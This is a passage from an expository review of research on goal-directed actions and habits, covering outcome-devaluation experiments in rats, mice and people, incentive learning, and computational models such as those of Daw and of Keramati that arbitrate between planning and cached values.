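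Having a choice between two foods may have kept the rats sensitive to devaluation. A rat with one lever and one food has little need to remember which food it earns. A rat that moves between a lever and a chain sees one food stop and another start each time it switches, so it keeps experiencing the link between action and food that Dickinson thought essential. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) gives some support to this idea. Rats in these experiments worked under several reward schedules for several outcomes, and their pressing remained sensitive to devaluation after at least 470 rewards, even on an interval schedule that delivered a reward only once every 90 seconds on average. Earlier work with a single schedule had found that habits appear sooner when rewards are sparse.

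Sensitivity to outcome devaluation does not always decline steadily with training. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats on an interval schedule for two, eight or sixteen days, with ten or eleven rats in each group. Each rat then ate either ordinary chow or its training food for an hour before a three-minute lever test without reward. Only the rats trained for eight days were sensitive to the devaluation. The rats trained for two days kept pressing for the devalued food, although they had hardly had time to form a habit through repetition. Perhaps they had not yet learned which food the lever brought. This test cannot distinguish a rat that does not yet know what its action leads to from one that no longer uses that knowledge.

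Researchers usually infer that an action is a habit from the absence of a difference, which is weak evidence when groups are small. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (2026), 20 ordinary mice showed no significant decline after long interval training (p = 0.17), while 15 BTBR mice did (p = 0.032). The paper concludes that BTBR mice are slow to form habits. But a p-value of 0.17 is compatible with a real decline in the ordinary mice, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ.

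Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, compared two groups of mice directly. They held each mouse's head still, so that future experiments could image the same brain cells from day to day, and placed two levers within reach of its forepaws. Pressing one lever earned a nutritional drink, chocolate for some mice and vanilla for others. At first every press was rewarded, and the mice took five days on average to learn to press. After one day on a short interval schedule, 27 mice worked on a schedule with an average wait of 30 seconds, some for two days and the others for seven.

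Before each test a mouse drank freely for 45 minutes, on one day the flavour it had worked for and on another day the other flavour. It then had ten minutes at the levers without reward. Mice with two days of interval training pressed much less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. Mice with seven days pressed about as much after either flavour (p = 0.63), and the effect of devaluation differed between the groups (p < 0.0001). In a separate check, eight mice could tell chocolate from vanilla and preferred the one they had not just drunk.

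Manusky and colleagues also ran an *omission test*, which changes the effect of pressing without devaluing the drink. For an hour, the drink arrived every 20 seconds without any pressing, but each press restarted the clock, so a mouse would get the most by not pressing. The seven-day mice pressed more than the two-day mice and received fewer drinks, and they still pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day. Unlike an extinction test after devaluation, this test gives the mouse continual evidence of what its presses now do, so the persistence is another example of a habit that new experience corrects slowly. The persistence did not require a permanent change, since overtrained mice became flexible again when the researchers inhibited part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain.

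Five extra days of training made these mice insensitive to devaluation, though Colwill and Rescorla's rats stayed sensitive after extensive training. The number of training days therefore predicts little about sensitivity unless one also knows the schedule, the number of foods and how the animal finds out when to press.

### Signals that tell the animal when to press

Vandaele and colleagues suspected that habits form more easily when a clear signal precedes the action. In their main procedure, a lever slid into the chamber once a minute, the rat pressed it five times, and the lever withdrew as the reward arrived. They compared this with a chamber in which the lever was always present and every fifth press produced a reward. They varied the reward (a pellet or a little sugar water), the amount of training and the method of devaluation.

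| Lever | Reward | Rats | Method of devaluation | Sessions before each test | Did pressing fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears for each trial | Sugar water | 5 | Feeding | 5, 17, 43 | After 5, but not after 43 |
| Appears for each trial | Pellets | 5 | Feeding | 5, 17, 43 | Yes, every time |
| Appears for each trial | Sugar water (control drink with equal calories) | 11 | Feeding | 5, 15 | No |
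| Appears for each trial | Sugar water | 12 | Feeding, then illness | 5, 12 | No, by either method |
| Appears for each trial | Pellets | 11 | Feeding, then illness | 5, 12 | After feeding, but not after illness |
| Always present | Sugar water | 10 | Feeding | 5, 22, 43 | Yes, every time |

The rats that worked for sugar water support the idea. When the lever was always present, they stayed goal-directed for 43 sessions and kept checking the food tray between presses. When the lever's arrival signalled each trial, they became insensitive to devaluation within weeks or sooner. They also soon stopped checking the tray between presses and completed their five presses quickly and regularly. The lever's arrival was their cue to start and its withdrawal was their cue to collect, so they could do the whole sequence without anticipating the sugar.

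The pellet results are harder to interpret. The same rats pressed less after eating their fill of pellets, but pressed as much as ever after the pellets had made them ill. On the usual definition, their pressing was goal-directed by the first test and a habit by the second. Vandaele and colleagues favour habit. They suspect that the rats pressed less after eating pellets because the pellets reduced their hunger more than the control meal of sugar water did, not because they wanted pellets in particular less. The rats had also kept pressing when the researchers weakened the link between pressing and reward by giving them free pellets between trials, though Vandaele and colleagues concede that this treatment may have been too mild to affect even a goal-directed rat. If they are right about fullness, some results elsewhere that look goal-directed may need to be re-examined.

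A clear signal may even override the protection against habit that comes from training with two actions. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), signals indicated to rats which of two levers would be rewarded. After lithium chloride had given the rats an aversion to the pellets, they still pressed during the signals about as much as rats injected with harmless saline. Similarly, on the journey home from work, the familiar junction may be enough to trigger the turn towards the old address.

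### Learning what a food is now worth

A planner relies on a stored value for each outcome, and that value can be out of date too. The evidence comes from experiments that Balleine and Dickinson began around 1990. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes the basic finding that rats that learn to press for food while hungry do not immediately press less when they are no longer hungry, and rats that learn while well fed do not immediately press more when they become hungry. They adjust their pressing only after they have eaten the food in the new state. In another experiment, hungry rats learned one action for pellets and another for a sugar solution, and the researchers then made them thirsty instead of hungry. The rats did not work harder for the solution until they had drunk some while thirsty.

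These rats press for food they don't need, but not out of habit. After a full rat has eaten a few pellets away from the lever, it presses less in its next unrewarded test, even though it has had no new experience of pressing. A cached value for pressing could not change in this way, so the rat must know that the lever brings pellets and must use a stored estimate of what the pellets are worth. Balleine and Dickinson call the updating of that estimate through eating or drinking *incentive learning*.

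*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports the same kind of learning in mice. The experiment made mice hungrier, let some of them drink sugar solution while in that state, either in the training chamber or in the home cage, and then measured their pressing for five minutes without reward.

Incentive learning also occurs when illness devalues an outcome. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes two theories of how illness reduces a rat's pressing for sugar solution. In the first, a rat that falls ill after drinking the solution comes to treat it as a sign of illness, so one bout of illness should be enough to reduce pressing. In the second, the illness leaves a hidden link that the rat discovers only when it next tastes the solution and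 finds it disgusting, so it should press as before until then. Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press for sugar solution in a single session and then made them ill. Only the rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less.

This may be why the usual procedure works. Experimenters commonly pair the food with illness several times, and in each later pairing the rat tastes food that has already made it ill. Similarly, a rat fed to fullness eats that food as it grows full. Both methods therefore include incentive learning without a separate step.

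Rescorla then reported results that seemed to contradict Balleine and Dickinson. His hungry rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another, fell ill once after one of the rewards, and worked less for that reward although they had not tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues traced the disagreement to the food tray. Rats had to push open a panel to reach the food in their apparatus, but not in Rescorla's. In the earlier Cambridge experiments, rats had pushed the panel less as soon as the food lost value, without tasting it again. Their lever pressing, which was one step further from the food, had dropped only after they tasted it.

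Their 2005 experiments tested whether distance from the food was the deciding factor. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in a fixed order, a lever press and then a chain pull for half of them and the reverse for the others. After fifteen sessions with water as the reward, they had one session with sugar solution. Lithium chloride made eight rats ill immediately afterwards and the other eight ill six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. Both groups had performed each action about six times a minute in the sugar session. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had been ill immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much.

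A further experiment made all the rats ill straight after the sugar session, then gave half of them the sugar solution again and the rest water. In the test, the rats that drank the solution performed the initial action less than those that drank water, but the groups did not differ on the final action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions next to the food depend on a reaction to the food and its surroundings that changes immediately, while actions further away depend on the value the animal has learned by consuming the food.

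When the sugar solution was available again, the rats that had become ill immediately after the sugar soon slowed down on both actions, unlike the interval-trained rats of 1983. Both groups had worked on an interval schedule, but the rats that slowed down had earned sugar in only one session. Feedback evidently corrects a newly learned action faster than it corrected the pressing in 1983.

Persistent pressing therefore has at least two possible sources. The animal may have an outdated cached value for pressing, or it may correctly predict what pressing brings but have an outdated estimate of what that outcome is worth. Experimenters can distinguish these by letting the animal taste the food while the animal is in its new state. If pressing then falls without any further experience of the lever, the animal was planning with an old estimate of the food's value. The rats that learned while hungry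 and were then sated were still pursuing food as a goal, but were mistaken about how much they would enjoy it. Their persistence does not suggest that they had come to want pressing for its own sake.

### A cue for salt that becomes attractive at once

Some learned values can change before the animal tastes the outcome again. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) ran a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater straight into rats' mouths through a small tube, because rats find it disgusting and would not drink it. Just before each infusion, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a pleasant sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Touching the levers did not affect what was delivered. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned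 away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that make the body behave as if it were short of sodium. The next day the researchers presented the levers without the solutions, so that the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, pushing it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever stayed as high as before, and they continued to ignore the third lever.

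Later in the same session, the salt solution followed the lever again. The rats now licked their lips at it about 40 times as much as before, a response that researchers interpret as pleasure. But tasting the solution did not make the lever any more attractive than it had already become. Once the rats' sodium levels returned to normal a few days later, the lever lost much of its appeal, again before they had tasted the strong salt in that state.

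The temporal-difference rule cannot produce this result if the rat has learned only one number for the lever. That number was negative, and nothing had happened to raise it. Under the rule, the lever would become attractive gradually, as the rat met it and then enjoyed the salt. Robinson and Berridge argue that the animal works out the attraction afresh at each encounter, by combining what it has learned about the cue with its present bodily state. This requires the rat to have learned that the lever predicts salt in particular, since a rat that had learned only that something unpleasant follows would have had no reason to approach the lever when it needed sodium. They admit that practice in approaching the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive, but that practice cannot explain why the salt lever became attractive and the third lever did not.

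The finding does not conflict with incentive learning, because the lever in this experiment was only a cue. Nibbling it did not bring the salt, whereas the full rats in Balleine and Dickinson's experiments had to act to get their pellets. *The positive valence system* makes the same distinction, and reports that changes in hunger or thirst act directly on responses to cues but not on actions that earn a reward. The results for the panel that rats pushed to reach the food also fit this distinction, since the panel was right beside the food and the rats adjusted their pushing without tasting the food again.

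However, a signal's effect on behavior does not always depend on the current value of the food it predicts. Eder and Dignath describe hungry rats that learned that one signal meant sugar and another meant pellets, and separately learned to pull a chain for one food and press a lever for the other. Each signal made the rats work harder for the matching food. After one food had made them ill, the rats worked less for it overall, but its signal still increased their effort as much as before. Eder and Dignath suspect that the aversion in such studies is too weak to suppress the signal's effect. Another possibility is that a signal reminds the rat which food it predicts, but not the food's value, and so triggers the action associated with that food.

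Robinson and Berridge extend their result to addiction. They suggest that if the state of the brain can make a hated cue attractive, drugs that alter the same circuits could make a cue for an already pleasant drug more compelling than any remembered pleasure would warrant. The wanting would then exceed the cue's learned value, whereas an overtrained rat keeps performing a learned action after the reward has lost its value. In the salt experiment, at least, the wanting still depended on the need for salt. The rats gnawed a lever that gave them nothing, but they largely lost interest in it when they no longer needed salt.

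## Outcome devaluation experiments in people

The best evidence that repetition turns actions into habits comes from rats, and psychologists have struggled to reproduce it with people. The one early success was an experiment by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009). Volunteers in a brain scanner looked at abstract pictures. One picture meant that a certain key could earn them M&Ms, and another meant that a different key could earn them Fritos corn chips. Rewards came on an interval schedule with an average wait of ten seconds. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the keys for three minutes without rewards. People who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were full of, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

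De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) looked for the same effect in five experiments, reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. The last two closely copied the snack procedure, but without the scanner.

| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks with foot pedals | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected one electrode |
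| Avoiding loud noises with foot pedals | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Earning coins with two keys | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture, in the same people | A "stock market crash" made some coins costly |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate their fill |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate their fill |

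Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of these experiments. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode by 74 per cent and kept avoiding the other shock. In the noise experiment, people with 96 trials per signal distinguished the two signals about as well as people with four. People with 48 trials did slightly worse than people with four (p = 0.028), which on its own could look like the start of a habit.

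The snack experiments are more puzzling. The New York participants had pressed about three times a second during training. Once they were full of one snack, they slowed their pressing for it by only 0.24 presses a second after one day of training and 0.40 after three, and sped up slightly for the other snack. So they kept pressing for food they had just eaten their fill of, and the data favoured, by about four to one, a model in which training length made no difference.

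In a further test, the Amsterdam participants named the snack they still wanted to work for and were told to respond only for that one. They then saw each picture for 0.8 seconds. They pressed about 22 times for the snack they had chosen and fewer than three times for the other. A plain instruction was enough to stop nearly all the pressing that had continued before, even in people who had pressed over 11,000 times.

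Two more studies then tried to reproduce the 2009 result. Pool and colleagues ran the snack experiment at several sites and registered their main analyses in advance. Gera and colleagues (2023) ran it in a scanner, because the stress of scanning might have encouraged habits in the original experiment. In both studies, people reduced their pressing for the devalued snack by similar amounts after short and long training.

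### Quick habits, or food that people still wanted

Pool and colleagues then sorted their participants by how much their pressing had changed after the meal, an analysis they had not preregistered. Most people in both training groups had barely adjusted. Pool and colleagues concluded that the task produces habits so readily that one day of training is enough for many people and two more days add little. Gera and colleagues found a similar split and drew the same conclusion.

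Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The evaluation of devaluation*. They argue that habits suit stable surroundings, and that an animal that formed habits within a day would also form them in unstable surroundings and get stuck. They add that a habit should be stronger after three days than after one, and that a good test should detect the difference. These arguments carry limited weight because they assume that habits grow slowly with repetition, which is part of what the experiments were meant to test. One day of training in New York also included about 1,900 presses, which is not obviously too few to form a habit.

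Their other objection is that participants don't have to eat the snacks they win in the test, so a person who is full can sensibly earn crisps for later. Some may press because they think a high score will please the experimenter, or because pressing is less boring than sitting still. Others may stop eating before they are full, out of embarrassment or to get home sooner. All of these people would seem to be acting from habit while pursuing a goal. Smokers in one experiment kept responding to cues for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, but Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that the smokers knew the craving would come back. Similarly, one well-known study found that stressed people kept working for a food after eating their fill of it, but when other researchers spoiled the food's taste instead, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it.

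Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people who said they habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) does report an effect of training length, and attributes earlier failures to find one to unfamiliar laboratories and training compressed into too little time. But *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that participants' pressing levelled off after only three blocks of training, and cites earlier work in which habits grew little between a few days and several weeks of practice.

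### Money that becomes a loss

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested their objection by replacing the snacks with money. They recruited 123 students in Málaga and excluded 16 who had not learned which picture went with which reward. Of the remaining 107, 55 trained for one day and 52 trained for three days, completing six times as many blocks. A rewarded press produced an image of a diamond or a gold bar, and both added the same amount to a final payment of up to €15. After training, a message announced a crisis in which one of the two items would now reduce the person's money. People rated how pleasant they found each item, then returned to the keys with no rewards shown.

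Pressing for the item that now cost money fell sharply in both groups, while pressing for the other stayed high. The size of the drop did not depend reliably on the length of training (p = 0.17), as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, but the sorting method that Pool and colleagues had used again produced two groups, with 71 people whose pressing changed a great deal and 36 whose pressing changed less.

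The larger, sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people with three days of training (77 per cent) and 31 of the 55 with one day (56 per cent). If training built habits in this task, the group should have included a smaller share of the people with three days of training, or at most an equal share. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that the people with more practice understood the task better and found the announcement less confusing.

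The 36 people classed as insensitive adjusted, on average, about as much as the people classed as sensitive in the snack experiments. Some of them never pressed for the costly item during the test, but the sorting method still labeled them insensitive because they had pressed so little during training that their scores barely changed.

Insensitivity was also linked to weak devaluation. The 36 insensitive people rated the costly item as less unpleasant than the 71 sensitive people did. Across all 107 people, a wider gap between the ratings of the two items went with a larger change in pressing (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the older snack data and found the same relation, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's study and 0.28 in Gera's. The drop in hunger did not correlate with the change in pressing in either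 study, so what mattered was how much less a person liked that particular snack.

Even the largest of these modest correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people, although a single rating is a crude measure and would hide some of a stronger relation. The correlations support the view that some people who kept pressing still wanted the snack, but they do not explain why the others kept pressing. The experiment also changed both the reward and how it was devalued, and it had no snack group for comparison. An announcement about money may prompt people to think about consequences in a way that a full stomach does not. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the tests that do detect an effect of long training in people also rely on instructions.

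### Responding before there is time to think

Those tests use time pressure. Since planning is slower than looking up a stored response, a person with a strong habit might still behave flexibly when given time to think. If so, the snack and money experiments could have created habits without detecting them, because people pressed at their own pace.

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) controlled how long people had to prepare a response. Participants had to respond exactly on the last of four evenly spaced tones, and the picture indicating the correct response appeared at a random point before that tone. They had learned four pairings of picture and response, some in a single session and others over several days. The researchers then changed the correct response for two of the pictures. When people had little time to prepare, they often gave the old response, more so after long practice than after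 short. With more time, the effect of practice disappeared. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports that long practice similarly biased people at response times of about half a second to a second, and hardly at all at two and a half to three seconds.

Hardwick's test, however, changes which response is correct without devaluing any outcome. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether time pressure also uncovers habits after devaluation. Two groups of people received the same training, then one was tested with a devalued outcome and the other with changed responses. The participants guided an avatar called Sam, who liked meeting people and being in nature. Four coloured buildings stood for organisations, and participants learned whether Sam should phone or cycle to each one. A correct response earned points and a picture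 of faces or a landscape. After 1,440 trials over six sessions, 29 people learned that Sam was now bored of one of the two outcomes, so they should not respond to the buildings that led to it. Another 28 learned that two of the buildings now required the opposite response. Both groups had to respond on a tone, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The result with relearned responses matched Hardwick's. At the shortest preparation times, people responded correctly 89 per cent of the time to buildings that had kept their old response and 64 per cent of the time to buildings whose response had changed. For the buildings whose response had changed, they gave the old response about 28 percentage points less often at the longest preparation times than at the shortest.

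In the devaluation test, by contrast, people responded slightly *more* often for the outcome that Sam was bored of when they had more time, by about six points at most. Much of this rise came from two participants who did the opposite of what they were instructed to do. Without them, the rise was reliable only between 0.8 and 1.1 seconds. Rafei and colleagues then calculated a habit index, which is 1 minus the gap between how often a person responds for the valued outcome and how often for the devalued one, so 0 means perfect discrimination and 1 means none. With more time, the index fell by up to 0.06 from 0.38, whereas the equivalent index for relearned responses fell by 0.41 from 0.50.

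Rafei and colleagues take the small fall in the index as a sign that devaluation, too, reveals less habit when people have more time to prepare. But their other figures suggest that the index fell mainly because people responded more often for the outcome they wanted. On valued trials, people failed to respond about 21 per cent of the time with the least preparation, and four to six points less often when they had longer. On devalued trials, they held back about 83 per cent of the time with the least preparation, and more time did not reliably change this. There is little sign here that habit drives responses when time is short.

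Holding back a response may just be easier than replacing it. Rafei and colleagues describe earlier work in which long practice made people worse at withholding a response only for pairings they had known long before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Their own experiments had no group with short training, so they cannot show how many of the early errors came from practice and how many from haste. With only two options, a random slip would often match the old response.

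Their participants had also begun to forget the outcomes. They correctly answered 93 per cent of questions about which building led to which kind of picture in the first session, and 79 per cent just before the final test. The researchers then refreshed their memories. People who knew less before this reminder discriminated less well (r = −0.39, leaving out the two contrary participants). Someone who has forgotten which building leads to the boring outcome will make mistakes about when to stop, however carefully they deliberate. But people who had come to rely on cached values would not need to remember the outcomes. Because everyone had long training, the experiment cannot separate ordinary forgetting from a change in how people choose.

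### The two-step task

Devaluation tests examine a response after a person has learned it, so they cannot show how the person learned it. The *two-step task* is one way to study that learning. On each trial a person chooses between two pictures, A and B. A usually leads to one second screen and B to another, but on 30 per cent of trials the chosen picture leads to the other's usual screen. Each second screen pays out with a probability that drifts slowly, so people have to keep learning.

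The informative trials are those that follow the rare route. Suppose someone chooses A, lands by the rare route on B's usual screen, and wins a coin. A learner that credits the action that came before the reward will choose A again. A planner will switch to B, because B leads to the rewarding screen more often.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner leans towards | Planner leans towards |
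|---|---|---|
| Usual route, coin | A | A |
| Usual route, no coin | B | B |
| Rare route, coin | A | B |
| Rare route, no coin | B | A |

In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) combined this task with devaluation. Ninety people played online for gold coins in one version of the game and silver coins in another. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, a message told players that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would add nothing to their earnings. The sensible course was to stop responding in that game, since each choice would still cost a cent. Players did not see the results of their choices for the rest of the test.

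Many people either stopped completely in the worthless game or carried on exactly as in the other game. People whose earlier choices had shown more planning were more likely to stop (p = 0.004). The strength of their model-free learning did not predict whether they stopped (p = 0.67). A second experiment with 95 people used a single game in which one first choice usually led to gold and the other to silver, so people had to use what they had learned about the routes to avoid the worthless coin. Planning again predicted sensitivity to devaluation (p = 0.0002), and model-free learning again did not (p = 0.70). De Wit and colleagues cite two other studies with the same pattern.

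This experiment is less open to the complaint about incomplete devaluation. Between the announcement and the test, people had four seconds in which they were free to collect coins from a display, and on average they took 5.4 of the valuable kind and 0.6 of the worthless kind. In the first experiment, people's selectivity in collecting coins did not predict their selectivity in the game. Some people evidently paid a cent each time for a chance at coins they would not have picked up from the display. In the second experiment, people who collected more selectively and who understood the instructions better tended to adjust more, but neither factor explained away the link with planning.

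The lack of a link between model-free learning and sensitivity to devaluation is awkward for the theory that habits are cached values. If the theory is right, people who learn in a more model-free way should build stronger habits and so adjust less after devaluation. In the first experiment, the estimated effect was very slightly in the opposite direction, but it was uncertain enough that a small effect in the predicted direction remains possible. Defenders of the theory could say that the measure is unsuitable, since it records how far the last reward sways the next choice, while an entrenched cached value might barely change from trial to trial. Gillan and colleagues also fitted a fuller model that tracks learning over many trials, and found no connection between a person's learning rate and sensitivity to devaluation. But that model uses a single weight for the balance between model-based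 and model-free learning, so it cannot distinguish a person who plans more from one who relies less on cached values. The experiments do support the claim that people who plan can adjust after devaluation. Those who don't adjust may fail to because they plan too little, whatever they rely on instead.

### Cues for a worthless currency

If people sometimes persist because they don't bother to plan, a strong enough reason might make them plan. Eder and Dignath argue that habits are under motivational control in the sense that people let a habitual tendency run until the consequences would be worse than the effort of stopping it. In their experiment, after lemonade had been spoiled with a bad-tasting additive, a cue for it no longer made people work harder for it if they had to drink it straight after the test, but the cue kept its effect if they had to drink it later.

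Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, looked for this control in the brain, following a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection. Forty-one people played stockbrokers in a scanner. They learned that symbols stood for companies trading in particular invented currencies, and separately which buttons earned those currencies. When a company's symbol later appeared, people pressed the button for the matching currency more often, although the symbol did not affect what they earned. The researchers then announced that one currency had become worthless.

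Once one currency became worthless, people almost stopped pressing for it. With a neutral symbol on screen, they went from about ten presses in eight seconds to one. The symbol for that currency also stopped increasing pressing, while the symbols for the other two currencies still did. In an earlier brain-imaging study, by contrast, people ate popcorn or sweets until they were full, and the cues for those foods still influenced their choices. The currency lost all its value at once and the food probably did not, so the difference fits the view that apparent insensitivity often comes from incomplete devaluation.

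Eder and colleagues had predicted in their registration that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex would be more active because people would be holding back the urge to press. In their theory, this region determines when control is worth the effort. Activity there instead fell relative to the neutral symbol. The fall is hard to interpret because the largest change between the two tests was a rise, for no obvious reason, in the response to the neutral symbol itself. Eder and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to ignore the symbol for the worthless currency, or that stopping took no effort.

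On either reading, what the currency was worth at the time affected how people responded to its symbol. But participants had never practised pressing a button while its symbol was on screen, and they had not used the buttons for long. The researchers chose this design to study the influence of a cue without the effects of repetition. It therefore cannot show whether a response that someone has made thousands of times to the same cue would also stop as soon as the reward became worthless.

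## What changes when an action becomes a habit

Devaluation tests show whether an animal still takes the food's worth into account when it presses the lever. They don't show what makes it press once it ignores that worth. The usual hypothesis is that an overtrained rat has switched from planning to looking up a cached value. But this doesn't explain why a rat that can plan would stop planning, and some psychologists and neuroscientists doubt that a habitual rat looks up any value at all. If they are right, a rat that keeps pressing after the food is devalued has no outdated value to classify as an end or an error.

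### Two systems and a rule for choosing between them

Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the brain contains both a planning system and a caching system, and that the animal acts on whichever system's estimate of an action's value is less uncertain. Each system assigns probabilities to the possible values of each action, and the spread of that distribution measures the system's uncertainty. This uncertainty reflects ignorance rather than chance, so an animal that knows for certain that an action earns a reward half the time is not uncertain about the action's value.

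Early in training the planning system is less uncertain than the caching system, because it makes faster use of each new experience. Both become more certain with practice, but never completely, because the model assumes that the world may change and so gradually discounts old observations. Each step of the planning system's search also adds some error that practice does not remove, which represents limited memory and the possibilities an animal leaves out. Pressing the lever is one step further from the food than visiting the tray, so planning it adds more error. After long training in the simulations, the caching system was more certain about the lever, while the planning system was still more certain about the tray. The simulated rat therefore kept pressing for devalued food but visited the tray less.

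In a version with two actions and two foods, the animal has less experience with each. The planning system makes better use of limited experience, so it stayed the more certain of the two systems even about the lever. This would explain why Colwill and Rescorla's rats remained sensitive to devaluation after long training. Daw and colleagues admit that the evidence about tray visits is weaker. In the experiment they simulated, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

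Daw and colleagues write that the habit and planning systems pursue "identical rational ends", and reject some economists' earlier description of habits as impulses that interfere with reason. On their account, a rat that presses for spoiled food is relying on the estimate that had been more dependable, but that estimate could not reflect the experimenter's change. Its outdated value is a mistaken forecast of the same reward that the planning system forecasts correctly.

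The account also gives a new explanation of incentive learning. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the food in a new state makes the planning system's existing estimate of the food's value more certain, rather than supplying that estimate, and so makes the planning system more likely to control behaviour. If so, a rat without a working caching system would adjust its pressing without tasting the food again, whereas on the standard view it would still need to taste it.

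The weak point of Daw and colleagues' model is the fixed error they add to planning. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, call this error ad hoc. They also point out that the model's planning system calculates a value for every action even when the animal is going to use the cached one, so habit saves no time. But animals do speed up with practice. A rat new to a T-shaped maze often pauses at the junction and looks both ways before moving, and it does this much less as it gains experience.

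### When thinking is worth the time

Keramati and colleagues suppose instead that the animal plans only when the likely improvement in its choice is worth more than the time planning takes. Their caching system also stores a range of possible values for each action. The animal can use these ranges to work out, without planning, how much it would gain on average by learning an action's exact value. Learning the value helps only if it changes the choice, either because the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out to be better than the favourite. The animal compares this gain with the reward it would expect to miss while planning, which is the planning time multiplied by the average reward per second it has lately been earning.

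For example, an agent early in training might think pressing is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.6, and know that resting is worth 0.2. Its average estimate for pressing is 0.3, so without planning it would press. If it planned, half the time it would discover that pressing was worth 0, rest instead, and be 0.2 better off. The other half of the time it would press anyway and gain nothing. On average, then, planning gains it 0.1. If planning takes two seconds and the agent has been getting 0.02 of reward a second, it gives up 0.04 by planning. That is less than the 0.1 it gains, so it should plan. After long training, it might be sure that pressing is worth between 0.8 and 1. No value in that range would make it rest, so planning gains it nothing and it presses at once.

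In the simulations, an agent with 40 training trials was still planning when the food lost its value, and it cut its pressing immediately. An agent with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and it kept pressing. As its presses went unrewarded, its average reward fell, so it gave up less by taking time to plan. The estimated value of pressing also fell towards that of the alternative, so the better choice became less clear. Eventually planning was worth the time again, and the agent adjusted its behaviour.

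In this model, a stale value does harm in two ways, because the agent uses it both to choose an action and to decide whether to think about the choice. If the agent is sure that pressing is worth at least 0.8, its own estimates give it no reason to reconsider, even if it has just learned in its home cage that the food is disgusting.

The model also fits the time people take to choose. Novices respond more slowly when there are more options, and long practice removes the difference. The simulated agent shows the same pattern, although its delay rises linearly with the number of options, whereas people's delay rises logarithmically.

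The table compares the two models with Dickinson's account, in which an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences its rewards rising and falling with its effort.

| Situation after long training | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
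| Two levers, foods of clearly different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

The accounts agree about the two arrangements that experimenters had tried by 2011. Keramati and colleagues knew of no test of the other two at that time. Their model predicts that planning continues whenever two options are close in value, because it remains unclear which is better. Dickinson's account predicts a habit when both levers deliver the same food, because switching between them doesn't change what the animal gets.

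The main weakness of Keramati and colleagues' model is that it assumes the planning system has perfect knowledge. In a new task, an agent would waste time consulting a planning system that has not yet learned anything about the task. The rule also ignores information that reaches only the planning system, as Keramati and colleagues acknowledge with the example of spoken instructions. People in the Amsterdam snack experiment almost stopped pressing for one snack when instructed to. In this model, an instruction gives the agent no reason to start planning because it does not alter the stored ranges. The same feature lets the model explain why rats keep pressing for a devalued outcome, but it makes it hard to explain why people follow instructions.

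### Planning a few steps and then using a stored value

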